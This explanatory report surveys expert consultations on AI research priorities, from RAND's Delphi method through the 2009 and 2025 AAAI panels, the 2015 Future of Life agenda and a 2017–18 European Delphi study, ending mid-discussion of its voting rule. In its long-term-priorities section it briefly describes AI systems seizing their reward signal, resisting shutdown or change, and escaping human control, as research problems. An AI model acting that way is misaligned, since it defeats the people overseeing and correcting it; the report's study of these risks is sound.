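# What expert panels say research on beneficial AI and responsible autonomous machines should address

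## What is an expert consultation on AI research?

In 2017 three researchers at the University of Southampton asked a panel of specialists what research would address the issues that beneficial AI and responsible autonomous machines raise, and why that research mattered. The panellists worked in fields such as law, philosophy, robotics, sociology and computing. The organisers wanted the answers to help the European Commission plan its research funding, according to Taylor, Pickering and Boniface's progress report on the project, *D2.2 NGI Guide V2* (2017).

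An expert consultation is an organised attempt to collect the judgement of selected specialists on a set question. It usually ends in a research agenda, a published set of research priorities. These are questions or lines of work that the participants think someone should study. Some agendas rank them, but many do not.

### The terms in the question

Beneficial AI is AI that people develop so that they gain from it while avoiding its harms. The phrase became common through an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January of that year in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." This explanation is narrower than the phrase, since a machine can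 do exactly what its owner wants and still harm everyone else. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) go further in the agenda behind the letter, an article with the same title. They call for AI that benefits society, and include research on unemployment, legal liability and privacy.

In their briefing note to the experts, Taylor and colleagues defined responsible autonomous machines as autonomous algorithms or applications of AI whose actions people must be able to explain and to govern by law and ethics. This requirement applies when a machine is safety-critical or significantly affects people's lives. Their standard example was the self-driving car, but a program that turns down loan applications would qualify on the second ground alone. Despite the word "responsible", the definition does not make the machine answerable for what it does. Who or what should be answerable was one of the questions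 the organisers left open.

They left "autonomous" undefined as well. Most of these exercises use the word loosely, for a machine that acts without a person deciding each step. In a self-driving car, for example, the passenger picks the destination and the car decides when to brake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting on AI safety, more strictly defines a newer kind of machine, the AI agent. An agent makes plans to achieve goals, adapts during multi-step tasks, and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight", for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents.

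The Singapore text, one of the largest exercises of 2026, covers general-purpose AI such as large language models, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do them. It therefore excludes self-driving cars, which were the model case in 2017. When a topic appears on only one of the two lists, the reason may be this difference in scope rather than disagreement among the experts.

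### Why funders and governments ask experts

A funder with a fixed budget has to choose between lines of work whose results may be years away. In *Expert Survey*, a study led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) describe three shortages that limit technical safety research: money, researchers with the right skills, and knowledge of which directions reduce risk most for a given effort. Consulting experts directly helps only with the third. Without expert guidance, they argue, the most visible laboratories and prevailing methods may draw attention away from less publicised work that would achieve more.

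Expert consultations on AI research rely on opinion because nobody can test systems that have not been built, though evidence would be a better guide if there were enough of it. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, made the general case for expert judgement long before AI was a policy question. Brown wrote that planners need it when they must choose between several courses of action and have no theory for predicting the consequences of each. They need more than one expert because experts disagree, and few planners would base a decision on a single specialist's opinion.

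AI also involves several disciplines. Russell and colleagues point out that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits instead of being thanked for the lives saved. Whether that happens depends on liability law, which engineers are not trained in. Self-driving cars also need rules for weighing a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and Russell and colleagues expect that writing these rules will take both ethicists and computer scientists.

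Taylor and colleagues considered an open public survey but decided against it, because respondents would select themselves and the organisers could not tell whether they knew the subject, were biased, or together covered enough fields. These objections are fair, but inviting experts means the organisers select the respondents instead, and they acknowledged that this choice determines the results.

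### Four forms of consultation

The exercises differ in who writes the list of options, whether anyone votes on it, and whether the participants' names are visible.

In a **signed agenda**, a few authors write the list and other people endorse it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted theirs with input from attendees of a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people had signed the accompanying letter by the time their article appeared online. Nobody voted on the items. The names are public, and much of the letter's influence comes from them. The signers include Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and many other AI researchers. But readers can learn very little from a signature about the signer's view of any one priority. The letter is a few paragraphs long, and the attached agenda is a collection of examples that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe as far from exhaustive.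 People who worried only about autonomous weapons could sign it, as could people who worried only about jobs.

In some consultations, a committee drafts a list of research priorities and conference participants comment on it before it is published with their names. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft by eight experts, who drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the science, and on other published agendas. More than 100 people attended the conference and commented, and the text went through several rounds of changes. A larger committee produced the 2026 edition in the same way. Both editions name the contributors, and neither mentions a vote, so "consensus" in the title means that the drafters found wording they judged broadly acceptable. The documents don't record whether any participant thought a priority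 was not worth funding.

In a **Delphi study**, the experts propose the options in their own words, and the organisers condense the answers into a list. The panel then votes on the list, usually more than once. The panellists do not know who the others are during the study, but they may identify themselves later. Several members of the European panel did so and are credited as co-authors in its final report, Taylor, Pickering and colleagues' *Responsible AI* (2018).

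**A rating survey.** The organisers write the list, and each respondent scores items on it once, without seeing what anyone else has answered. O'Brien and colleagues took their list from published reviews of the field, revised it after talking to about 15 specialists, and collected the ratings anonymously. Respondents gave each research area two scores from 1 to 5, according to how far they agreed with two statements:

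- *Importance:* solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, where severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- *Tractability:* about $10 million of extra, targeted money over the next two years would bring significant and measurable progress.

Such exact definitions affect the answers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that research that needs ten years or a billion dollars will score badly for tractability, however much good it might eventually do.

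Only the Delphi study and the rating survey produce counts, so only they can show how many experts disagreed with an item. The signed agenda and the conference draft can include far more people and have room to explain why a problem matters. Some consultations mix the four forms. For *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the security company Irregular, with RAND and other co-authors, took advice from more than 20 experts and ranked areas by importance and cost-effectiveness, which made it an authors' agenda that used survey scales.

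The exercises are also not independent of one another. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote the 2015 agenda with one other author, and both sat on the Singapore committees in 2025 and 2026. Where the documents agree, it may be partly because some of the same people wrote them.

### How the Delphi method works

Researchers at RAND devised the Delphi method in the early 1950s for a question that nobody could settle by experiment. They asked seven experts to choose the best set of industrial targets for a bombing campaign and to estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a given amount. The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. According to Brown, the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest by the end. RAND did not release the results until 1962. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to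 the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion that a group of experts could offer.

Delphi uses questionnaires instead of a meeting of the seven experts, and an organiser passes their arguments round without names. Brown lists what tends to go wrong in meetings: one forceful person dominates, people want the group's approval, and they are reluctant to give up an opinion once they have voiced it in public. Brown illustrates the steps of Delphi with a forecast of the world's population in the year 2000.

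1. The organisers choose the experts. Each expert estimates the population and also rates their own competence on the question.
2. The organisers send back the median estimate and the interquartile range, which is the range of the middle half of the answers. The experts may revise their figures, and they now give reasons. Some of RAND's experts expected a low figure because birth control would spread, and others a high one because medicine would lower death rates.
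3. The experts receive the new median and range with a summary of the reasons on both sides. They say which arguments fail to convince them, and why.
4. The experts receive the counter-arguments and give a final figure. The median of these final figures is the group's answer.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider it, so some pressure to conform remains even though the answers are anonymous. Details vary between studies, but *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reduces the method to three features: anonymous answers, feedback controlled by the organisers over several rounds, and a statistical score for the group's opinion. The experts' answers usually converge over the rounds. The chapter on the European study discusses whether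 they also become more accurate.

Organisers can't take the median of experts' proposals for a research agenda, so they have to adapt the procedure. They first ask a broad question, which the experts answer in their own words. They then merge answers that make the same point and turn each point into an assertion, a statement that the panel can agree or disagree with. In later rounds the panel votes on the assertions, and the organisers may use the panel's comments to rewrite contested ones for another vote. An assertion reaches consensus when the votes meet a rule that the organisers have set. There is no standard rule, so a claim that the experts reached consensus means little unless the reader knows which rule the study used.

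RAND developed Delphi for forecasting, but Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, cite studies that used it to set research agendas in medicine, art therapy and school counselling. Their own study used Delphi to set an agenda for research on forecasting AI progress. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 answered open questions about what researchers should study and with which methods. Twelve of the 15 then rated the collected suggestions for importance and feasibility.

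### Priorities, principles, risks and forecasts

Experts also produce lists of ethical principles for AI, which look much like research agendas but set out how people should build or use AI. A research priority names something that nobody yet knows how to do well enough. "A self-driving car must be safe" is a principle, and building such a car involves two different research problems, verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, which Russell and colleagues phrase as "Did I build the system right?" Validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs, which they phrase as "Did I build the right system?" Their example of a validation failure is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt, which fulfils its specification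 perfectly.

In its briefing note, the European consultation asked how the Commission could turn the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference on beneficial AI, into a research agenda. Principles and research questions are hard to keep separate in practice, and some of the statements the panel later approved read more like principles.

An expert consultation can also rank risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged which risks were most likely to produce the most severe harms, as MIT Sloan reported. A grave risk may call for a law, or for better use of existing methods, and further study might add little, so a ranking of risks can't serve by itself as a list of research priorities. In the terms of the 2025 rating survey, it bears on importance but not on tractability.

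A forecast differs from all of these because events can prove it wrong. Anyone could compare the RAND panel's estimate with the population in 2000. No later event can settle whether verification deserves more money than labour economics, because that depends on values as well as facts.

The table lists the AI exercises mentioned so far and an early panel that the 2015 signatories cited as a forerunner. The AAAI, an American association of AI researchers, convened the panel to consider the field's long-term future.

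| Year | Organiser | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | AAAI | Panel of the association's president |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Signed agenda |
| 2017–18 | University of Southampton, for a project with European Commission funding | Delphi study |
| 2020 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Delphi study |
| 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues | Rating survey |
| 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI | Conference draft |
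| 2026 | International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, Singapore | Conference draft |
| 2026 | Saeri and colleagues | Delphi study (of risks) |
| 2026 | Irregular, RAND and others | Authors' agenda with rankings |

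## What research have AI researchers' own bodies asked for?

### The 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, convened a panel to study how AI might affect society in the long run. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, and Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, describe them as leading AI researchers. The panel was to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, whether people might lose control of them, and what useful work researchers could do in advance.

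The panel worked by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, and the chairs liked the association with scientists taking responsibility for their work. But they didn't want readers to take the comparison further, because the biologists had just learned to modify genes and had recently halted some of their own experiments, while AI researchers in 2009 openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

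Several members presented the panel's deliberations at a conference that July, according to IJCAI (2009), and the chairs published an interim report in August. The report reappeared in a book three years later as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). It is a few pages long and contains phrases such as "overall skepticism" and "some panelists" but no counts, so readers can't tell how many members held each view.

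One subgroup examined the pace of AI and the fear of losing control of it. Its members reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. They doubted that this would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and they suggested a campaign to explain why to the public. They still wanted more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", so that fewer of those behaviours would come as a surprise. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and work out how likely its different versions were.

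The subgroup on shorter-term challenges made the most concrete requests. Its members wanted AI methods that protect people's privacy while letting services adapt to each user. They wanted machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and pass control to a person smoothly. They also worried about malware that would study its victims over a long period and then act in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks but recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any evidence of them appeared.

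A subgroup on ethics and law considered machines that make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical therapy or a military target. It asked who is liable when such a machine causes harm that nobody foresaw. It also discussed machines that seem to care about their users but feel nothing. The subgroup recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

Horvitz thought that one panel could not deal with all this, and he persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study with a new report every five years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) proposed 18 topics for it. The interim report barely covers some of them, including the effect of AI on jobs and its use to manipulate voters. Another was the slow adoption of AI in hospitals, which he believed was already causing deaths. He kept loss of control on the list, arguing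 that research might show that the feared outcomes were impossible and, if it didn't, could show how to make them less likely.

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

### The 2015 agenda: economics, law and ethics

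The agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), the organisers invited AI researchers from universities and companies, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. They kept the press out, and nobody could share another person's statements without permission. These rules probably made the discussion franker, but outsiders can't trace which participants asked for which item. Russell and colleagues credit two other people with major input to the first draft and thank many others for comments, including Horvitz, Selman, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal scholar Ryan Calo. They call their agenda a natural continuation of efforts such as the 2008–09 panel.

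"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides its recommendations into short-term and long-term priorities, and the short-term part begins with economics. It calls for forecasts of which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and how this will affect wages. It also calls for studies of markets such as insurance and finance, where software that predicts people's behaviour could disrupt existing businesses, and of which policies would help people who lose work, from apprenticeships to a basic income. History has many examples of groups who did not need to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar today, and researchers could study why some of them flourished. GDP per person may be a poor measure of welfare in a heavily automated economy, so the paper also recommends developing better measures.

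Russell and colleagues present most of their items on law and ethics as questions. They ask whether existing internet law can cover liability for AI or whether AI needs its own law, and whether national standards should settle how a self-driving car weighs injury against damage to property. Their longest list concerns autonomous weapons. They ask whether these weapons can comply with humanitarian law, whether a ban could define "autonomy" precisely enough to be enforced, and, if governments allow the weapons, how commanders can keep a particular person responsible for each attack. The remaining questions are how the right to privacy applies to machines that can interpret camera footage and phone calls, and what part computer scientists should play in settling these legal and ethical issues.

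Russell and colleagues warn that their agenda is only a set of examples, so the absence of a topic isn't evidence that they thought it unimportant. They also don't rank the items, so the agenda wouldn't help a funder decide which ones to support.

### Four ways a system can fail

The technical part's four headings are verification, validity, security and control. Validity here means what validation checks. To illustrate all four, suppose a self-driving car's specification requires it to stop before any obstacle in its lane.

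Verification concerns whether the engineers built the system right. If a programming error makes the car lose track of one obstacle when two overlap in the camera image, and it hits a cyclist, the car has violated its specification. Mathematical proof can rule out such errors in some ordinary software. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers have checked against a formal specification. A car is harder to verify because its designers know only part of the environment it will meet. One approach is to prove that the car acts correctly given the information it has.

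A car that learns is harder still. Learning theory does offer guarantees, of the form

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers. In words, the system will very probably be nearly right. But most of these results hold only in simplified settings, for example when all the training examples come independently from the same unchanging source. Even then they need impractical amounts of data.

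Validity concerns whether the engineers built the right system. Even if they prove that a self-driving car meets its specification, it can still behave badly. Russell and colleagues write such a proof as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and either part may be wrong. The assumptions φ may be false, for example if they include that the cameras can see the lane markings, but snow has covered them. The requirements ψ may also be wrong. If they make the car stop for every obstacle, it may stop for a plastic bag on a motorway and be hit by the lorry behind. Engineers can't prove that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. People have to decide what good behaviour is for each use, and any rule they choose must need little enough computation for the car to apply it in time to prevent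 a crash.

Security concerns whether an outsider can make the system misbehave. Even if a car handles plastic bags and snow correctly, an attacker could get in through its internet connection and delete obstacles from its map. Russell and colleagues ask for software without exploitable bugs, which overlaps with verification. They also want AI that detects intrusions, and ways for connected machines to work out which other machines to trust.

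Russell and colleagues phrase the question of control as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" For example, a passenger sees that the car isn't slowing down and grabs the wheel, but the software takes five seconds to give up control. They propose research on handing control between machine and driver, and on which decisions most need a person's limited attention. The 2009 panel made nearly the same request. Russell and colleagues make theirs chiefly for vehicles and weapons, where they say only that human control "may be desirable".

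The scheme is useful because solving the problems under one heading doesn't solve those under the others. A car that provably meets its specification can still fail because the specification is wrong or because someone hacks the car. Organisers of international safety meetings reused the distinction between verification and validation in 2025 and 2026.

### The long-term half

The long-term priorities matter if researchers have a non-negligible chance of building machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues don't estimate that chance. They compare the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They also note that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

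The Rutherford story is weak evidence, since optimistic predictions about AI have failed too. The insurance argument is better, but early research is useful as insurance only if it applies to the machines people eventually build. In 2015 nobody could be sure it would, because nobody knew what very capable machines would look like. Russell and colleagues ask for only "a modest investment", which is about as much as the argument can support.

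They then go through the same four headings again.

- Under verification, the new difficulty is a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. A proof about the first version doesn't cover the tenth. The system would need to establish that each successor is reliable, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the obvious method: a powerful formal system that vouches for another one like itself in this way becomes inconsistent.
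- Under validity, the specification gets much harder to write. For a machine that acts in every area of life, it would have to cover most of what people care about. Even a literal encoding of the law was far out of reach, and it would have worked badly, because legislators rely on people to interpret the law sensibly. Russell and colleagues suggest machines that learn what people want, for instance by inferring it from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Training by reward has a problem of its own, since a capable system may take over the reward signal instead of doing the task.
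- Under security, the threat may now come from the system itself. If nobody has solved validity and control, engineers may need "containers" that keep a badly behaved system away from the outside world.
- Under control, the difficulty is that a machine that has been switched off can't finish its task. A system that picks the best actions for completing the task will therefore tend to avoid being switched off or changed. Researchers call a system without this tendency *corrigible*, and Russell and colleagues thought that work on corrigible systems looked tractable.

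Under the heading of control, the 2015 authors also propose research on a possible intelligence explosion, and they quote the 2009 panel in support, including its scepticism. The two groups asked for some of the same work, although the panel thought the danger remote and the 2015 authors thought only that it could not be dismissed.

### What a signature shows

Russell and colleagues reported "nearly 7000 signatures" on the open letter in the printed magazine and over 8,000 in the online text. A later count on the letter's own page is 11,251.

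A person could sign the letter without believing that AI is dangerous. Eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel, including both chairs, are among its prominent signatories. Some of them may have changed their minds since 2009, as Selman reported of the field in general, but they didn't need to do so to sign. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both signed, though they have long disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

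A signature shows that someone was willing to support this kind of research publicly, which mattered in 2015. Critics had called the agenda "anti-AI", a charge that Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest". The letter describes work on the effects of AI as a significant expansion of a field that had mostly developed techniques without regard to their purpose. When the heads of major laboratories and past presidents of the AAAI signed it, younger researchers could see that such work was respectable.

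But the number of signatures doesn't measure how strongly the signers felt, or what they would have given up to fund the research. It also doesn't show what share of researchers agreed with the letter, because nobody can tell from the list how many, if any, read it and declined to sign. The letter was better at getting attention than at measuring opinion. The grants that followed it are covered in the chapter on whether anyone has acted on the priorities.

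### From research questions to principles

Two years later the Future of Life Institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage it, and tried to distil the list into principles. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose founders took part, describes the resulting 23 principles as a major outcome of the meeting.

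The first two principles concern research, and Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019) reproduces them. The first makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of AI research, in place of "undirected intelligence". The second calls for investments in AI to come with funding for research on its beneficial use, and lists questions for that research to answer. Most of these questions would fit in the 2015 agenda. One is how to make AI systems robust, so that they do what people want "without malfunctioning or getting hacked", which covers verification, validity and security. Another is how automation can make people richer without taking away their resources and purpose.

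In 2015 Russell and colleagues argued that the research was worth doing. The Asilomar participants raised nearly the same questions, but said that funding for AI should come with funding for this research. They didn't say how much, or which question should come first, so a funder who accepted the principle still had to find a research programme. The European consultation of 2017–18 set out to fill this gap.

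### The AAAI's 2025 panel

The AAAI convened another presidential panel in 2024, this time on the future of AI research as a whole. Its president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced AI researchers, who worked with her from that summer to spring 2025, mostly in monthly calls. Fifteen other specialists helped with particular chapters. Their report, AAAI (2025), has 17 chapters on subjects from reasoning and hardware to geopolitics, each with a list of open research questions.

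Unlike the 2009 and 2015 efforts, this panel also surveyed the wider community. It received 475 responses, 67% of them from people affiliated mainly with universities and 19% from corporate researchers. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Judging by the decimals in the published percentages, about 160 people answered on ethics and safety and 167 on agents. People presumably chose the topics they cared about, so it means little that 67.5% of the ethics and safety group found the subject relevant to their own research. The chapter on robots and other embodied AI includes a warning about this bias, and the other chapters should have included one too. There is no fully separate exercise to compare the results with, since the Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures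 for AI Research* (2025) also drew on roundtables at that year's AAAI conference.

Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. They argue that it is misleading to separate "ethics" researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, from "safety" researchers, who study future catastrophes. A self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is unsafe today, and building a machine that might well wipe out humanity would be unethical. They also think the field lacks the technical and regulatory means to deal with the risks, and that current methods for aligning AI with what people want tend to be "extremely brittle".

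They ask broader research questions than the 2015 agenda did, and with less confidence. They ask whether engineers should check a system for safety during design, before release or continuously afterwards, and whether formal verification of neural networks is possible or "hopeless". They also ask what early signs would show that a system was escaping human control, and who is responsible for a system when different groups have built its parts. On alignment, they ask whose preferences count when people disagree and some of those affected have not yet been born, which the 2015 agenda barely touched. Finally, they ask whether AI research, which has rarely gone through ethics review, should do so.

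The survey respondents were more concerned with present problems. Asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% chose misinformation, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. Large majorities favoured multidisciplinary work (85.5%), education (74%) and technical research (72%) as ways to make AI safer, and 61% favoured regulation. Respondents could choose several answers, so these figures measure approval rather than priority. On a question that forced a choice, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred pursuing artificial general intelligence directly, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

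Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the chapter on agents, note that researchers have studied software agents since the late 1980s. Agents working for different people may have conflicting goals, so much of the early research was on negotiation and cooperation. Dignum and Wooldridge aren't sure how well the builders of agents based on language models know this work. They ask for research on how such agents can negotiate and make decisions together safely, and on designs that stay transparent and affordable as the number of agents grows. Respondents saw three main obstacles: a mismatch between a language model's general knowledge and what a particular system needs (60%), the difficulty of interpreting the models (59%) and security (51%).

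Safety gets only a brief mention in the research challenges on agents, but in the chapter on evaluation, Karen Myers calls more directly for ways to test the safety of agents that can act in the world. She argues that standard verification and validation are not enough for AI systems, because nobody can test such general systems exhaustively and some change after release. In the survey, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back AI research. The panel wrote most of this in late 2024, when many companies selling agents were new. Its members have since returned to the subject, and AIhub (2026) reported a follow-up discussion of the agents chapter in June 2026.

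### How the requests changed

The table compares what the two AAAI panels and the 2015 authors asked for on the subjects that recur.

| Subject | 2009 panel | 2015 agenda | 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking behaviour | Methods to understand and verify complex systems | Verification and validity, short and long term | A science of evaluation; doubts about formal proof |
| Loss of control | Unlikely, but define it better | Systems that don't resist shutdown | Early warning signs; fail-safe designs |
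| Misuse and attack | Malware that learns about its victims | Preventing manipulation; containers | Cybercrime, deepfakes, toxic compounds |
| Liability | Unforeseen acts of autonomous systems | Self-driving cars and weapons | Systems built from many parties' components |
| Jobs and wages | Not in the interim report | Four items on economics | No chapter |
| Machines that seem human | Effects of simulated emotion | No item | Psychological harm to children |

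Views on loss of control changed the most. The 2009 panel wanted to reassure the public about it, but in 2025 Conitzer and Russell called it the "obvious consequence" of making machines more capable than people. The change partly reflects what AI could do by 2025 and partly who was writing, since Russell was also the first author of the 2015 agenda. The survey doesn't show whether most AAAI members would put it so strongly.

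Economics, by contrast, became less prominent. It opened the 2015 agenda, but the 2025 report had no chapter on it, and Conitzer and Russell mention mass unemployment only in passing, as one of the long-term worries. This is odd, because far more people were using AI at work by 2025. The most likely explanation is that the 2015 agenda was written with advice from economists, while Rossi's panel consisted of AI researchers, who tend to propose research they know how to do.

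Seven of the 25 members of the 2009 panel, including Horvitz and Selman, served again in 2025. The 2009 panel had recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. In 2025, 95% of the survey's respondents expressed interest in multidisciplinary research, but Conitzer and Russell still found many barriers to it. They were also still asking which of their questions computer scientists should answer and which belong to other disciplines.

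## How was the 2017–18 consultation on responsible autonomous machines carried out?

Unlike the chairs of the AAAI's 2009 panel, the organisers of the European consultation published the vote on every statement that met their rule for consensus, along with many of the voters' comments, so readers can judge how strong the agreement was. But only twelve experts answered the opening questions in detail, and only eight took part in the last vote.

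The University of Southampton's IT Innovation Centre ran the consultation for HUB4NGI, a project that the European Commission funded to support its Next Generation Internet programme. Steve Taylor, one of the three organisers, managed the questionnaires.

### Why the organisers chose this subject

Self-driving cars became a subject for an internet programme because people kept mentioning AI when earlier consultations asked about the future of the internet. Taylor and Boniface (2017), in *D2.1 NGI Guide V1*, combined nine of these sources: two large public surveys and seven expert workshops, panels and conferences. They copied quotations into a spreadsheet, tagged them with keywords, counted the keywords and sorted related ones into nine themes. They also read speeches by two European commissioners to see what the Commission already knew.

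One of the nine themes was "responsible machines", under which Taylor and Boniface listed questions that the sources had left open. Could an AI system ever be a legal entity that answers for its own actions? Should regulators control how developers design AI, or only how people use it? Who will fix a dangerous fault in a safety-critical program if its developer has gone out of business?

The organisers then looked for themes that mattered to society, offered scope for research and were not yet in the Commission's plans. Taylor and colleagues explain in their interim report that the organisers ruled out privacy and decentralised infrastructure because the Commission already planned to fund them, and trust and security because it was already well known. They also ruled out the power of a few large internet companies, the slowness of legislation and the distribution of wealth, because they couldn't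 see how technical research would help. That left responsible autonomous machines and "echo chambers and fake news", each of which was to have its own consultation. NGI's *Next Generation Internet* (2017) gives the same reasons.

The organisers chose responsible machines because the subject was important and the Commission had neglected it, although nobody had ranked it first. Privacy was the most frequently mentioned subject in the earlier consultations.

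### Finding the experts

Taylor and colleagues wanted 10 to 20 experts. They thought that fewer than 10 would probably not cover enough subjects, and that one person would struggle to manage more than 20. They expected 10–20% of invitees to take part, so they planned to invite 80 to 100 people.

The consultation's organisers began their search for experts with four subjects: the regulation of AI, its ethics, legal and moral responsibility for it, and its transparency. The literature on these led them to 13 more, including economics, psychology, robotics and superintelligence. They looked for candidates in highly cited papers, conference proceedings, university staff pages and the attendance lists of earlier internet consultations, and asked HUB4NGI's other partners for names. They invited 88 people, spread roughly evenly across the subjects.

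This is a sensible way to find people with a reputation, but it favours academics, because company engineers publish less and rarely have staff pages. The eight experts who became co-authors of the final report all worked at universities or research institutes, including one at Southampton itself.

Everyone invited received the briefing note and its two open questions, on what research was needed and why. The organisers estimated that the whole study would take each expert one or two days of unpaid work. Fourteen people (16%) responded, and 12 of them answered the questions in detail.

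Taylor and colleagues list the 12-person panel's subjects as algorithmic accountability and explainable AI, applications of AI, bias in automated systems, epistemology, law, machine ethics, philosophy, robotics and sociology. The list doesn't include economics, or the study of AI risk and superintelligence, although the organisers had searched for experts in both. The panel therefore probably had no economist when it later voted 7–0 for research on the economic effects of AI. The list doesn't include psychology either, though one co-author, David Danks, was a professor of philosophy and psychology. Four of the eight co-authors held posts in philosophy, and two more specialised in the ethics of machines or robots.

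### Turning answers into statements

Two of the researchers read the 12 answers separately. Each copied every passage that gave an expert's opinion or recommendation and summarised it in a sentence. They then merged summaries that made the same point and counted how many experts had made it. The two met, compared their lists and agreed on 33 assertions under six themes: ethics, transparency, regulation and control, social impact (later called "socioeconomic impact"), design, and responsibility.

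Taylor and colleagues describe this analysis as entirely inductive, with themes drawn from the answers rather than from a scheme prepared in advance. Yet four of the six themes match the four subjects the organisers started with when they searched for experts. This overlap is unsurprising because the organisers had invited specialists in those subjects and sent them a briefing note about the same issues, so the list of themes is not an independent discovery.

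Merging also removed a lot of detail. The first assertion, that AI research should take ethics into account, combines suggestions from four experts. One had asked for research that draws on three schools of moral philosophy, and another for research on how people's understanding of the ethics of AI is changing. The panel approved the merged statement 10–0, but it is so general that probably no one would have opposed it.

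In some cases the researchers turned experts' questions into assertions. The assertion that certification of safe AI is needed, which also passed 10–0, was based on four passages from three experts. Only one of these passages says that certification is required. In the others, the experts ask how to show that a machine is reliable enough, what standard of reliability to set, and how far certification could work for algorithms that companies want to keep secret.

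Some panellists noticed the difference. One wrote, "I'm disagreeing with your summary statement, rather than the quotations." Another agreed with the quotations behind an assertion about responsibility but thought the summary oversimplified them. That assertion claimed both that people, not AI systems, bear responsibility and that developers are responsible for their tools. Taylor and colleagues later recognised that these were separate claims, but the panel had already voted on them together.

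The organisers did not formally measure how often the two researchers coded the same passage in the same way before discussing it. Taylor and colleagues thought this unnecessary because four of the six themes were clearly the same in both analyses, most assertions appeared in both, and the researchers settled the rest by discussion. Discussion catches careless mistakes, but it can't show whether two other researchers would have produced the same 33 statements. This matters more here than in an ordinary interview study because the panel voted on the researchers' wording.

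### The votes

Ten experts voted in the second round. For each assertion they could choose "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" or "not relevant", and add a comment. The organisers then combined the two kinds of agreement, and the two kinds of disagreement, and applied a simple rule. If *A* is the number who agreed and *D* the number who disagreed, the panel had reached consensus when

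*A* > 2*D* or *D* > 2*A*.

The rule requires one side to have more than twice as many votes as the other. The narrowest sufficient split is therefore 7–3 with ten votes and 6–2 with eight. With nine votes, 6–3 is not enough because six is exactly twice three.

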